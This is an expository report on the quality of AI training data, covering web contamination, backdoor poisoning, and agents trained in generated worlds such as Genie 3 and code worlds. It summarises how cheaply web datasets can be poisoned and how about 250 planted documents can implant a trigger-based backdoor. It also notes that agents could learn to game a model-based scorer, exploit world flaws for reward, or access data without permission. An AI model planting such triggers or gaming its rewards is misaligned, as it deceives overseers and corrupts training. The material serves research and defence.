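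Passwords are easier to verify, because software can test whether they work. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, scanned Common Crawl for passwords and API keys, which are codes that let one program use another company's service. The scan covered 2.67 billion pages from December 2024, according to CPO Magazine's *Nearly 12,000 Live API Keys for AWS, MailChimp, and WalkScore Found*. The Stack's *Teaching bad habits* reported that the company found 11,908 working keys and passwords. That is about one for every 224,000 pages.

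The scan doesn't fully support the title of Truffle Security's account, *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*, because Truffle examined the raw crawl, which developers usually filter before training. Many of the keys were in web forms and JavaScript code, and C4's rules, for example, would have removed any page with a curly bracket. On the other hand, the count leaves out the far larger number of strings that looked like keys but didn't work. Truffle Security points out that a model in training can't tell which keys work, so expired keys also teach it to write passwords directly into code.

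*Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports finding 1,748 valid keys to 14 services in a search of 10 million popular websites. About half the keys disappeared from the sites within two weeks after the researchers notified the people responsible. But deleting a key from a website doesn't delete it from earlier crawls, so the owner also has to cancel it.

### What the pipeline gets wrong

Pipeline errors can be much more common than toxic pages, especially in less widely used languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check five public multilingual datasets. The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair. Less than half of the sample was usable in 87 of the corpora, and no sentence was correct in 15.

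Language-detection software caused many of the errors. When text was in a language the software didn't support, it often labelled the text as a similar-looking language that it did. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi. In another dataset, 48 corpora labelled as sign languages held ordinary written text, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the original web pages had videos with sign-language interpreters.

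Translation datasets had less obvious errors, because the software meant to pair sentences with the same meaning sometimes paired sentences that only looked alike. For example, it matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In WikiMatrix, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, an average of 68% of the sampled pairs had this error. A model trained on such pairs could learn to change facts while translating.

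Averages had hidden these failures. English and a few other large languages were nearly perfect, so 93% of the sampled mC4 sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, compared with 72% when every language counted equally. Developers had also tested their datasets mainly on widely spoken languages.

The audit took little time. A volunteer could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while an unfamiliar language might take two hours of research. Even at two hours per corpus, all 205 would have taken about 400 hours. Volunteers didn't always need to know the language, either. In one dataset, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a sentence was correct. As with the labels of 80 Million Tiny Images, the size of the data doesn't explain why nobody had noticed the problems.

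These errors probably made models worse. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their quality scores with the performance of a translation model trained on similar data. Performance correlated more strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73) than with the total number of sentences (0.66).

Duplicates are another common error. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in LAION-2B-en and in RedPajama, an open corpus for language models, were exact copies of others. In OSCAR, another web corpus, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times. Many of the most repeated documents were messages refusing the crawler access, which it had saved in place of the page. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile, a popular open corpus, were also duplicates, but not all of these were errors, because its makers had deliberately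 repeated some sources.

Pipelines also let through questions that researchers use to test models, and a model trained on those questions can look more capable than it is. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets. They found that 67 of the sets did not appear at meaningful levels, but that RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect.

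Machine-written text, once a minor concern, is now a large part of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Using AI-text detectors and correcting for their known error rates, they estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share of pages was 11.6% on the best-connected websites, such as Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include many small businesses and personal pages.

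Whether machine-written pages count as contamination depends on what the corpus is for. Some are accurate, and a developer might be happy to keep them. Including them is a pipeline error if the developer wanted human writing and the software couldn't tell the difference.

### Planted text

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Earlier work had mostly assumed that an attacker could get the material in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) set out to check this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

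"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that an attacker could have spent 60 dollars on expired domains and controlled about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets examined, and older datasets tended to be more exposed. The researchers found a similar weakness in the regular Wikipedia snapshots that many text corpora include. They warned the datasets' maintainers, and those of six of the ten added a check that lets users detect whether a file has changed since it was collected.

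By 2026 planted text had reached at least one corpus that developers use. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code that look normal but are wrong. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three such tools. They found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people disclosed on Reddit, and one page in FineWeb. The true numbers are probably higher, since other people may run the same tools without announcing it.

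The cleaning software did little to stop the faulty code. Reviewers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples from one tool, but a public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of that tool's output, compared with 95.0% of real code. The software checks whether a file has the form of a normal program. Only someone who works through the code or runs it is likely to find that it doesn't do what it should.

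Some website owners plant instructions for visiting AI systems. Google searched Common Crawl for such instructions and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, although most seemed to be experiments or pranks, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The instructions target AI systems already in use, but a crawler can also copy them into training data.

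Propaganda can also reach a corpus simply because there is so much of it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) gives the example of Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles in 2024. Such an article can be false without being rude, so a toxicity classifier might well pass it.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

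Most of these audits report percentages, which are a poor guide to the danger from poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase, and the behaviour was to write gibberish after it.

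The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was therefore:

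250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be far harder to plant.

Even a large amount of clean text doesn't cancel the effect of the poisoned documents, probably in part because clean documents almost never include the trigger phrase. Each poisoned document changes the model's parameters slightly, making gibberish more likely after the phrase. An ordinary news article doesn't show the phrase followed by sensible text, so it does little to reverse that change, and adding more clean text mostly spaces the poisoned documents further apart.

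Souly and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The first is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for any dilution. The second, which they present as a hypothesis, is that a model may need a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. Training software adjusts the model once per batch of documents. When the team packed many poisoned documents into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, as the hypothesis would predict.

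They also tested directly whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters more. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% for a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

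When the team continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples, so 250 is not a general threshold. The 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl are not evidence of a working backdoor, since nobody had designed them around a trigger.

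The result still undermines the common belief that a larger corpus is safer. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant them and makes them harder to find. If the documents in the 260-billion-token corpus were as short as C4's, 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 2.5 million. A sample the size of Luccioni and Viviano's, 5.8 million pages, would include two or three, and a hate-speech detector would be unlikely to flag them.

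### The three kinds in a generated world

Pipeline errors have the closest counterpart in a generated training world, because the generator does the pipeline's job of producing what the agent learns from. If an agent puts a cup in a cupboard and the cup is gone when it reopens the door, the agent learns something false from an experience that looked normal, much as a translation model does from the mismatched prime ministers. A reward that scores a failed attempt as a success is like a wrong language label, and a generator that keeps producing the same few rooms creates something like duplicates. A toxicity classifier would not find any of these errors, because none of them is offensive.

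In the multilingual audit, the worst errors were in languages with little data, and the overall average hid them. A world model may likewise be least reliable in situations that were rare in its own training data, even if its average quality looks good, so those situations seem worth checking.

Common web content could enter a generated world indirectly, if the generator learned from it. GPT-2 continued harmless openings with toxic text, which shows that a model can reproduce such material without anyone asking for it. Hate speech could appear much more easily in a simulated website or conversation than in a simulated warehouse where a robot stacks boxes.

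Planted material would probably take the same route. Nobody can plant a document in an episode before it is generated, but someone could plant one in the generator's training data, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a large corpus might not dilute its effect. If the planted material gave the generator a backdoor, an agent would learn from it only if the trigger came up during practice and the generator's response affected what the agent saw or how it was rewarded. Souly and colleagues did not test a second model learning from the first, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

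## How agents are trained in generated worlds

How developers run the training affects how often a faulty or poisoned world misleads an agent and whether anyone would notice. In 2025 Google DeepMind trained its agent SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a world model that generates interactive 3D scenes. People had produced most of the agent's earlier training data, but AI models handled most of the training in the generated worlds.

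Other developers have a language model write a simulated business as ordinary software, or have the model make up the world in text as the agent acts. A person can inspect some of these worlds much more easily than others.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

The SIMA Team (2025) built the agent in *SIMA 2* from one of Google's faster and less capable Gemini models. The agent receives video frames and an instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It first learned from recordings of people playing ordinary games, then practised in those games on tasks that software could check.

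After that, it could learn from its own attempts in Genie 3:

1. Genie 3 generates a world, such as a candy store, from a text description or an opening image.
2. The agent receives a task, such as finding a lollipop.
3. The agent acts, and Genie 3 generates the next frames in response. Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal, according to a Google statement in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*.
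4. A separate Gemini model receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Its rubric rewards finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success.
5. The training software stores the attempt with its score and trains the agent on it. The improved agent then makes new attempts.

The team needed a model as scorer because a Genie 3 world has no internal record to check. In some research simulators, software can look up whether the agent has lifted a cube, and in many commercial games it can at least read messages on the screen. In Genie 3, the agent and the scorer both have only the picture. If Genie 3 turned a jar of sweets into a lollipop as the agent approached, the scorer would receive a video of an agent finding a lollipop.

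The team trained the agent in urban scenes and kept natural scenes for testing. In most tasks, the agent had to find its way to something. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original on most of the natural-scene tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The gains in natural scenes suggest that the agent learned more than the layout of a few streets. However, the team apparently measured these gains with the same Gemini scorer that supplied the rewards. The agent could have improved on this measure by learning to make videos the scorer rated highly, even if it got no better at finding things.

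The team ran a more independent check in ASKA, an ordinary Viking survival game in which the agent also learned from its own attempts. With people giving it instructions, the trained agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the earlier version. The team reports no similar test in Genie 3's worlds.

### Where people looked

The team doesn't say who wrote the tasks or the descriptions of the Genie 3 worlds, or how many there were. In ASKA, people wrote a fixed set of tasks for one experiment, and Gemini set the tasks in a second. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says Gemini sets the tasks in the general version of the loop, but that doesn't establish who set them in the Genie 3 worlds.

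| Part of the training | What people did |
|---|---|
| Recordings of ordinary games | Played the games, and gave instructions or described the play afterwards |
| Practice tasks in ordinary games | Explored the games and suggested most of the tasks |
| Scoring rubric | Compared pairs of attempts, which the team used to adjust the rubric |
| Genie 3 worlds and tasks | Not stated |
| Attempts in Genie 3 | No review reported |
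| Scores in Genie 3 | No review reported |
| Results | Compared the agent's scores before and after training |

Having a person write every description would not amount to reviewing the worlds. A description of a candy store doesn't determine what is on the shelves, and Genie 3 generates most of the scene only as the agent moves through it.

People influenced the rewards mainly by comparing attempts at the same task. A person watched two recordings and chose the more successful one. The team then adjusted the scorer's written rubric so that the scores matched a small set of these choices. For LAION's safety classifier, people similarly labelled some examples and software judged the rest.

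The SIMA Team doesn't report how often its scorer agreed with people, whereas LAION published an accuracy figure for its classifier. The recordings seem to have come from ordinary games, where objects such as a lollipop don't appear out of nowhere, so even good agreement on them would not show that the scorer can handle a world model's mistakes. Scoring videos is hard for people too. When the team used human raters to evaluate the agent in ordinary games, it collected five ratings per video because the raters sometimes disagreed.

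### Worlds written as code

A code world is a program that a language model writes and a developer stores. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a system called Agent World Model to make 1,000 code worlds. The system writes small simulated businesses, such as an online shop, where an agent can practise office tasks. Despite its name, it doesn't predict what happens next.

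People supplied the names of 100 popular websites, and OpenAI's GPT-5 used them to produce 1,000 scenarios with ten tasks each. For each scenario, it wrote a database, filled it with invented records, and wrote the tools an agent could use to search or change them. It also wrote code to compare the database before and after each attempt. The average world had 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code, and cost about 57 cents to generate.

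The main quality check was whether the code ran. If it crashed, the software sent the error message back to GPT-5 and asked for a correction, up to five times. Between 12% and 13% of the databases, sample records and programs failed on the first attempt. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage.

Code can run without doing what it should, so they also had two language models look for bugs in 100 of the finished worlds. *Agent-World* (2026), a similar project by Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance, used different checks.

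| Project | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Does each part run at the first attempt? | 12 to 13% failed |
| Agent World Model | Bug search by GPT-5.1 | 74 of 100 worlds had bugs |
| Agent World Model | Bug search by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83 of 100 worlds had bugs |
| Agent World Model | Do bugs make a task impossible? | 11.5 to 14% of tasks |
| Agent World Model | Errors during training | About 4% of attempts |
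| Agent-World | Do the tools compile and pass enough tests? | 1,978 worlds kept, from "over 2,000" |

Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs, so they are less serious than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues examined bugs by hand and found that 44% came from cases the code did not handle, such as a missing value. The impossible tasks are more serious, because an agent that does everything right still gets no reward. If the rate in the sample held for the 3,315 tasks used in training, roughly 380 to 460 were impossible.

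Throughout training, the agents failed between 24% and 28% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but up to about half of the failed tasks may have been impossible.

GPT-5, which wrote the worlds, also made the final decision about rewards, using the record of each attempt and the results of the database check. To test how reliable such judging is, Wang and colleagues had a newer version, GPT-5.1, judge 100 attempts five times each. Its verdicts were inconsistent for about 9% of the attempts, and those of two other models were inconsistent for 18% and 24%. This test would not detect a mistake that a judge made all five times.

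A reviewer reading one world at a time could easily miss something that all 1,000 leave out. For example, every task assumes that the user has already logged in, so the agents get no practice at respecting limits on access. Wang and colleagues warn that an overeager agent might look at data without permission.

Agent-World draws on web data more directly, because its databases hold material that a software agent found on the web. The team wanted more realistic records than a language model would invent. This gives web contamination another way into training, since the trained agent may read a private phone number or false claim that the software agent copied. The filters the team describes test whether the tools and tasks work, but don't check the data for private or false information.

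Those filters are also fairly lenient. A coding agent writes each tool along with its tests, and the software keeps the tool if it compiles and passes more than half of them. Another agent attempts each task five times, and the task stays if at least two attempts succeed. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gathered the data and wrote the tasks, the code and the scoring rubrics. If it got the way a refund works wrong, the same error could appear in both the world and the test. The only human step the team describes in building the worlds is three people sorting 50 category labels into 20 broader groups.

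Agent-World can also keep changing its worlds during training. After each round, software identifies the kinds of tasks the agent fails at and generates more tasks and data of those kinds. A review of all 1,978 worlds at the start would not cover these additions.

Even so, code worlds are the easiest kind to review, because the files exist before the agent begins. A person can read the program, inspect the database and repeat an attempt that seems wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest human inspection as a future improvement, "if resources are available". They trained on 526 of their worlds, which contain about a million lines of code. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person could read that code in under two working years, and a team of twenty in about a month.

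### Worlds simulated in text

In a text world, a language model writes the replies to the agent's actions, with no program behind them. If the agent asks to cancel a flight, for example, the model writes the reply that an airline's computer would have sent. Wang and colleagues cite several systems that work this way, including DreamGym, which appeared in November 2025.

The conversation is the only record of the flight in such a world. A database would still show the cancellation twenty steps later, but a language model might list the flight as booked. The agent could then learn that cancelling a flight doesn't work.

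Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having GPT-5 simulate their worlds in text, with the same tasks and tools. They trained language models of three sizes in both the code and text versions and tested them on three outside benchmarks. The models trained in the code worlds scored higher overall in all nine comparisons. On BFCLv3, which tests how well models use software tools, they scored between 64.5 and 70.2, while the models trained in the text worlds scored between 52.5 and 67.7.

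This is good evidence that a stored database is an advantage, although Wang and colleagues built the code worlds themselves and tested only one simulator. Text worlds may still be useful. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, practice in them raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 26% to 31%, but lowered the largest model's from 37% to 31%.

A text world leaves a transcript that a person can easily read. A reader might notice that a cancelled flight had reappeared, but could not look up which version was correct, because the simulator never stored the flight's status. Repeating the attempt may not help either, since a language model can reply differently to the same request.

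Before training starts, a developer can show a reviewer the simulator's instructions and the list of tasks, but not the thousands of replies the simulator will write during training.

### Worlds drawn frame by frame

Genie 3 and Genie 4 produce video worlds, in which a model generates each frame based on the previous frames and the agent's actions. Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, adds sound, more realistic physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Google began opening it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

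Google DeepMind's web page *Genie 4* lists several weaknesses in the model that matter for training. Objects may change or disappear, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around the scene. Written text is often legible only if it was in the original description. The model also has trouble with interactions between several people or agents. An agent trained in these worlds could learn that objects don't stay where it left them or that signs aren't worth reading. It might also learn to exploit such flaws for reward.

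DeepMind tested the model for harmful or malicious content before releasing it, but this doesn't address false lessons of this kind.

Sessions are also short. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. DeepMind's page lists a limit of about one minute of continuous interaction. The two figures may measure different things, but either would restrict training to brief tasks.

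A second model also affects what happens in Genie 4. According to Gangwar, a Gemini model breaks a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and changes the steps if the user intervenes. A reviewer trying to explain an odd event might therefore need Gemini's steps as well as the user's instructions.

If the developer stores the video and the agent's actions, a person can watch what happened. Anything outside the frame is much harder to check. A programmer can open a code world's database and look up a missing item, but Genie has no readable list of objects, only a large set of numbers inside the model. Entering the same description again could produce a different store, unless the developer also logged the random seed and other settings.

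| | Code world | Text world | Video world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before training | Program, database, tasks and tests | Simulator, its instructions and tasks | World model, descriptions and tasks |
| Record of an attempt | Tool calls and database changes | Transcript | Video and actions, if stored |
| Separate record of the world's true state | Yes | No | No |
| Same actions give the same result | Usually | Not reliably | Not reliably |

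### The time it would take to watch

Suppose that a developer trains an agent on a million attempts of ten minutes each. Watching them all at normal speed would take:

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = about 167,000 hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 83 years of work, only about a tenth of the time needed to look at each image in LAION-5B for one second. At the same assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, it would cost about 2.5 million dollars.

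Ten minutes is also much longer than Genie 4 currently allows. With one-minute attempts, the same calculation gives about 8 working years and $250,000.

Published training in code worlds is smaller still. Wang and colleagues ran up to 98,304 attempts for each model, in batches of 1,024. The table assumes that a person could read an attempt in two minutes. The last row shows how much more reading there would be if agents practised on the scale of the largest image datasets.

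| Training run | Attempts | Time for each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, one agent | 98,304 | 2 minutes | 1.6 |
| Short video attempts | 1 million | 1 minute | 8 |
| Long video attempts | 1 million | 10 minutes | 83 |
| Long video attempts at web scale | 1 billion | 10 minutes | 83,000 |

A total of a million attempts therefore doesn't by itself rule out human review. Timing is the larger difficulty. Reviewers could have checked LAION's images in any order, but an agent's next attempts depend on what it learned from the last ones. Inspection counts as review only if it happens before the agent trains on each batch of attempts, and expensive computers sit idle in the meantime.

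If each attempt in Wang and colleagues' training run had been a ten-minute video, one batch would have taken 171 hours to watch. A hundred reviewers could have finished it in under two hours, but reviewing 96 batches would have added about four working weeks to the training. A developer might accept that delay for an important system, but less readily for routine experiments. Reviewers would also have to judge whether each score was right, which takes more attention than spotting an offensive scene.

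### How far practice has gone

Training in video worlds is still at an early stage. The SIMA Team calls its work in Genie 3 an "initial step". It doesn't say how many worlds it used, but it describes a chosen set of urban and natural scenes, which suggests a small experiment. Researchers had trained agents inside learned models before, but most of those models imitated a limited set of environments.

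Google DeepMind still lists agents learning new skills as a future application of Genie 4, although it has begun robotics experiments in which Gemini plans a task and Genie 4 simulates it. Outside developers can also connect their own software to Genie 4 through the Gemini API. This could lead to more training in video worlds, but it is not evidence that anyone has trained agents this way on a large scale.

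Wang and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek generated thousands of code worlds for general-purpose agents when it developed DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model released in 2025. DeepSeek did not publish the worlds or the system that produced them, so outsiders can't inspect the worlds as they did LAION's datasets.

Generating more worlds can also improve training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that practised in only 10 worlds became worse at using tools, probably because it learned their peculiarities. Practice in 100 worlds helped considerably, and practice in 526 helped more. Developers of language models kept enlarging their web corpora after seeing similar gains.

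A few thousand worlds is still far fewer than the billions of pages in a web crawl, but code and text worlds are closer than video worlds to unreviewed training at that scale. Text worlds are slow and expensive to run because a language model has to generate the response at every step. Code worlds cost little to run once generated. Generating a million of them at 57 cents each would cost about 570,000 dollars, and reading their code at 300 lines an hour would take about 3,300 working years.

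## What filtering removes, misses and costs

Developers who train agents in a million generated worlds would probably use software to remove bad material, as they do with web data. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers used software to delete duplicates and sexual content from the corpus and scrub sensitive personal details before training an AI model called Beam.

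A filter has to detect something, such as a known file, a particular word or a resemblance to examples that people have labelled. How well it works in a generated world depends largely on whether that world still contains those things.

### Hash matching

Hash matching can only find files that somebody has already listed. When LAION repaired its dataset, matching against the two charities' lists alone would have missed nearly half of the links it removed.

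A frame from Genie 4 is new, so its fingerprint can't be on any existing list. A perceptual fingerprint, which tolerates small edits, might match if the model reproduced a listed picture from its training data, as Stable Diffusion has sometimes done with other images. Checking frames for such copies would take little compute, but it would miss new images of the same kind.

Hash matching is more useful before developers train the world model, when they can run it on the training images and videos. This removes known illegal material and keeps the model from memorising it, but doesn't stop the model from generating something similar.

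Hashing is also useful for code worlds, because they are stored files. Once a reviewer finds a fault in one world, software can use its hash to find every identical copy. It can also confirm that an agent practised in the version the reviewer read. If a language model rewrites even one line, the hash changes and someone has to review the new version.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter searches text for words on a list, which takes very little computing power. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of a project to keep dangerous biology out of a language model, describes checking more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms. Around 90% had fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks.

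C4's rule was stricter and removed any page with even one obscene word. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports Dodge and colleagues' finding that this blocklist was more likely to filter out mentions of marginalised groups. A word list can't distinguish a pornographic page from a support forum that uses some of the same words.

Keyword searches also make mistakes when a search term appears inside a longer word. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) give the example of a search for "brat", which also flags captions containing "celebration". Matching only whole words avoids that error but can miss a term inside a longer name.

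In text and code worlds, a blocklist has plenty of words to search, but many of them have ordinary technical meanings. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used 25 word patterns to remove examples of an agent destroying files or accounts. The patterns included "kill", "drop", "clear" and "clean", which are all common in harmless computer work, yet the filter still missed the command "purge_records". A developer who applied such a list to an agent's practice could remove most of the agent's chances to learn when deleting something is appropriate.

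Video worlds have little text to search besides the description that a user or another model wrote. A blocklist can reject a description that asks for a massacre, but it would accept "a busy kitchen" no matter what Genie then generated.

### Classifier thresholds

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more unwanted items but also removes more harmless ones. To choose a threshold well, the developer needs to know how the classifier performs on the data it will filter.

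Anthropic's researchers found that this can be hard to predict. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples for testing their classifiers. A large model following written instructions scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

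The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the smaller classifier. A model trained on the data filtered this way showed slightly more knowledge of these weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone did reduce this knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed from the generated ones in the test.

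If the developer of a generated world filters it with a classifier trained on web photographs, the classifier might do worse on the world model's frames, which can have odd lighting, distorted bodies or half-formed objects. Its published accuracy would be a poor guide to its accuracy on these frames. People would need to label a sample of them to measure that, and probably a new sample whenever the world model changed.

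Quality thresholds can also remove data about some people and places more than others. The DataComp project kept the 30% of image-caption pairs in CommonPool that CLIP scored as the best matches. Hong and colleagues found that this filtering was more likely to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already rare in the unfiltered data, and filtering made them rarer.

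For example, suppose that a group appears in 2% of the pairs, and that the filter keeps 20% of those and 30% of the rest. The group's share of the filtered dataset would be:

(2% × 20%) ÷ (2% × 20% + 98% × 30%) = about 1.3%.

The group would lose a third of its share even though nobody had decided to exclude it. CLIP probably gives lower scores to subjects it recognises poorly, so the next model has fewer examples of them to learn from. Large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites still passed both the CLIP filter and CommonPool's filter for unsafe content.

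Agent-World keeps a task only if a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, which could have a similar effect. This rule removes many impossible tasks, but it also removes possible ones that the model rarely solves, so the trained agent gets less practice at them.

Classifying video adds another problem because each attempt has many frames. If software checks one frame per second of a ten-minute attempt, it checks 600 frames. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames would flag about six per attempt, and a developer who discarded every attempt with a flagged frame could lose nearly all of them. The real loss would be smaller, since errors tend to cluster in the same scenes. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would keep more attempts but miss brief events.

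Unlike the pages in a finished web crawl, the agent can also change its behaviour in ways that affect what the filter catches. Suppose the software discards every attempt in which a classifier detects the agent's car hitting a pedestrian. Collisions outside the camera's view stay in the training data, along with any reward for arriving quickly, so the agent could learn to drive in a way that causes more of these collisions. A content classifier also can't detect a wrong reward, because the images can look normal.

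### Removing a whole concept

Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, because an image generator may be able to produce abuse images by combining what it learned from lawful images. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow this advice.

Creţu and colleagues tested how well it works. They compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in images and captions, and the best had a recall of 93.9%. That leaves many images in a large dataset. If 1% of 5 billion images show a concept and a filter catches 94% of them, the number left is:

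5 billion × 1% × 6% = 3 million.

The best detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the test images without children. The test used only pictures of people. On a full dataset of 2.3 million images, the filter removed a smaller share of the images without a child, about 22% based on our calculation from the team's figures. At that rate, cleaning the 5 billion images would delete about 1.1 billion harmless ones.

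Time and money also limited the choice of filter. For a larger dataset of 34 million images, the team estimated that the most accurate method would take 11,920 days, or nearly 33 years, and cost $23,400. They instead used a method that took nine days on eight graphics processors and had a recall of 87.3%. This left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the dataset.

The researchers then trained image generators on the filtered data. They could not lawfully or ethically test for abuse images, so they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none when people can download and retrain it. Even perfect filtering didn't protect a model from retraining. An existing model couldn't draw a cartoon character invented after its training, but it learned to after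 some further training on pictures of the character.

Filtering also changed the models' pictures of related subjects. Filtering one of the two datasets made playgrounds harder to generate, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had children in them. Models trained on either filtered dataset drew mothers who looked older.

A child wearing glasses is an imperfect stand-in, and companies that run their own models usually have other safeguards. The study is still strong evidence against relying on this kind of filter alone, especially for a model that anyone can download.

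Removing children from a world generator would create a different danger, because a household robot that had practised only in homes without children might be less safe around a real child. The developer could instead leave children in and remove adult sexual content, but Creţu and colleagues point out that such content is harder to define and so harder to detect.

### Combining permitted concepts

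Composition is a model's ability to combine concepts that it learned separately. An image generator can draw a red mushroom in a candy store without having trained on such an image, if it has learned what red mushrooms and candy stores look like. People want this ability because a model without it could only repeat familiar scenes. But it also means that a model can learn every part of a forbidden scene from a dataset that doesn't contain the scene itself.

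Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured in *No Safe Dose* how much unsafe output remains after filtering. They trained the same image generator several times on about 8 million pictures, each time changing the share that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, such as violent or sexual images. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce unsafe pictures.

| Flagged images in the training data | Unsafe images produced |
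|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 16.6% |
| None, after removing images flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |

Filtering made unsafe images less common without measurably reducing image quality. The strictest filter removed 14.7% of the training images, but about one in seven images the resulting model produced was still unsafe. Nearly all of these came from prompts designed to produce them. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe, however much unsafe material was in the training data.

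Friedrich and colleagues think the remainder comes largely from the generator's ability to combine concepts. Another part came from the text encoder, a ready-made component that converts the prompt into numbers. Replacing it with a version trained to be safer lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Cleaning the pictures could not remove what the encoder had already learned from other data. A world generator that uses a separate language model to plan its scenes could have the same problem.

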